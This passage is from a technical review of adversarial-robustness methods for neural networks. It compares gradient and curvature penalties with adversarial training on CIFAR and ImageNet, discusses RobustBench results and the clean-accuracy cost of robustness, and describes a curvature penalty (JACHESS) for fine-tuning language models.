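Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training and reached 92% of its robust accuracy against attacks of size 4/255. The gap in accuracy grew from 0.4 points at the smallest attack size to 4.5 at the largest, as one would expect of a linear approximation. Adversarial training also had the advantage of training on attacks of size 4/255. In a further test with 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below ten points for attacks of up to 32/255.

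The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, nearly as much as the 7.0 points that adversarial training lost. Raising the penalty weight to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points. So the robustness that Srinivas and colleagues gained on CIFAR-100 with almost no loss of clean accuracy seems to depend on the small size of their attacks.

Earlier gradient penalties performed poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the problem to ReLU. They replaced the activations in a trained ResNet-50, fine-tuned it briefly, and then trained it with each method for 50 epochs. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

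| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by less than 2 with adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy, so its training had failed. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, and in a ReLU network these derivatives miss the gradient's jumps at the kinks. Srinivas and colleagues trained a nearly-ReLU network with a gradient penalty without this failure, probably because their penalty was much weaker.

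Besides smooth activations, training needed an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and a low initial learning rate. The experiment shows that smoothness makes a strong gradient penalty trainable, but not that low curvature makes the finished network robust.

The same researchers got some robustness from a penalty that trains the gradient of a class's logit to resemble the edges in the picture, without constraining the gradient's length. A Swin-B trained this way had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. They had noticed that saliency maps followed the picture's edges in robust networks, with an average correlation of 0.56, while in the ordinary network the correlation was −0.45. The maps of the network trained with the gradient-norm penalty matched edges as well as those of the adversarially trained one.

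There seems to be no published successor that takes the gradient-norm penalty further on ImageNet.

### The leading benchmark results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 models in RobustBench's four main rankings, and the newest dated from 2024. The leaderboard therefore doesn't include ViT-L/2, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

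| Benchmark | Top of RobustBench, clean | Top of RobustBench, robust | ViT-L/2, clean | ViT-L/2, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | – | – |

All of these networks used adversarial training. No curvature-based method comes close to them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best figures given earlier were 38.5% for CURE and 52.8% for LLR, which penalizes the error of the linear estimate.

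Much of that gap comes from data and scale. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures generated by a diffusion model. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with only real pictures and 73.8% when 90% of the pictures were generated. CURE and LLR date from before such data were in use, and no one seems to have published a test of a curvature penalty with the same data and computing power. The Swin-B comparison is fairer, and in it the gradient penalty was 4.5 points behind.

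The leading results take a lot of computation for such small pictures. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs against a ten-step attack. At their reported speed, that takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, assuming 50,000 pictures per epoch. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million different generated pictures to reach 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. By their conversion rate, one high-end graphics chip running at full speed would take about a month to do 10²¹ operations.

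Closing the remaining gap with more computation is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 such chips. Part of the limit comes from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network and guessed what each one showed. Their guesses, together with GPT-4's answers, suggested that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original class. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%.

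The top RobustBench entries add a step after adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took adversarially trained networks, including the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, and inserted an operation before each activation that replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. This raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

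The operation makes a network more non-linear, because its output jumps at the edge of the flattened range. So the methods with the best current results do not, strictly speaking, have low curvature. The operation also has zero slope inside the flattened range, which blocks the gradients that an attacker would follow. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which gives some protection against overestimating robustness, but an attack designed for this operation could still reduce the gain.

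### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust network with earlier robust networks, so they don't show how much clean accuracy all of these networks have lost. Bunzel calculated the loss in several ways. The table's first column of figures compares robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture, where a published figure existed. The second compares the most robust network with the most accurate ordinary network of any kind.

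| Benchmark | Average loss, same architecture | Loss of the most robust network against the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 12.2 points |

These estimates are rough because the accuracies of the ordinary networks come from different papers and training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks also used extra data, which would make the loss in accuracy look smaller. The averages include weak models from as early as 2018. ViT-L/2 has since reduced the loss against the best ordinary network to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100.

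Even so, the loss of clean accuracy at standard attack sizes is many times the half point that adversarial training lost in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The cheaper methods also lower clean accuracy, CURE by 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and the gradient penalty by over 6 points on Swin-B. The smallest loss on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's ℓ∞ ranking is 4.3 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one.

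### Curvature penalties for language models

Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if adversarial training takes this much compute for tiny images, it may be impractical for large language models. Penalties that need less compute would be attractive there, but a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and a token can't change by a small amount. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, avoid this problem by differentiating with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

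Their method, JACHESS, penalizes the first and second derivatives of each layer's output. A layer has thousands of outputs, each with its own Hessian, so the method picks a few at random for every batch and estimates the norms of their derivatives with random vectors. Layers that are already steep get a smaller penalty, to preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning. The penalty needs no labels, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes a version that alternates between training on labelled text and applying the penalty to unlabelled text.

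Jukić and Šnajder tested JACHESS by fine-tuning models with up to 7 billion weights (BERT, three OPT models and LLaMA-2) on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. JACHESS improved accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning and similar penalties, and it brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. Using unlabelled text made the gain in accuracy considerably larger.

To test robustness, they perturbed the embeddings and corrupted tokens in the text. This is much weaker evidence than an adversarial attack would provide. A person attacking a language model through its text can only swap, add or remove whole tokens. Each change moves the embeddings a large distance, and low curvature at the original text guarantees little that far away.
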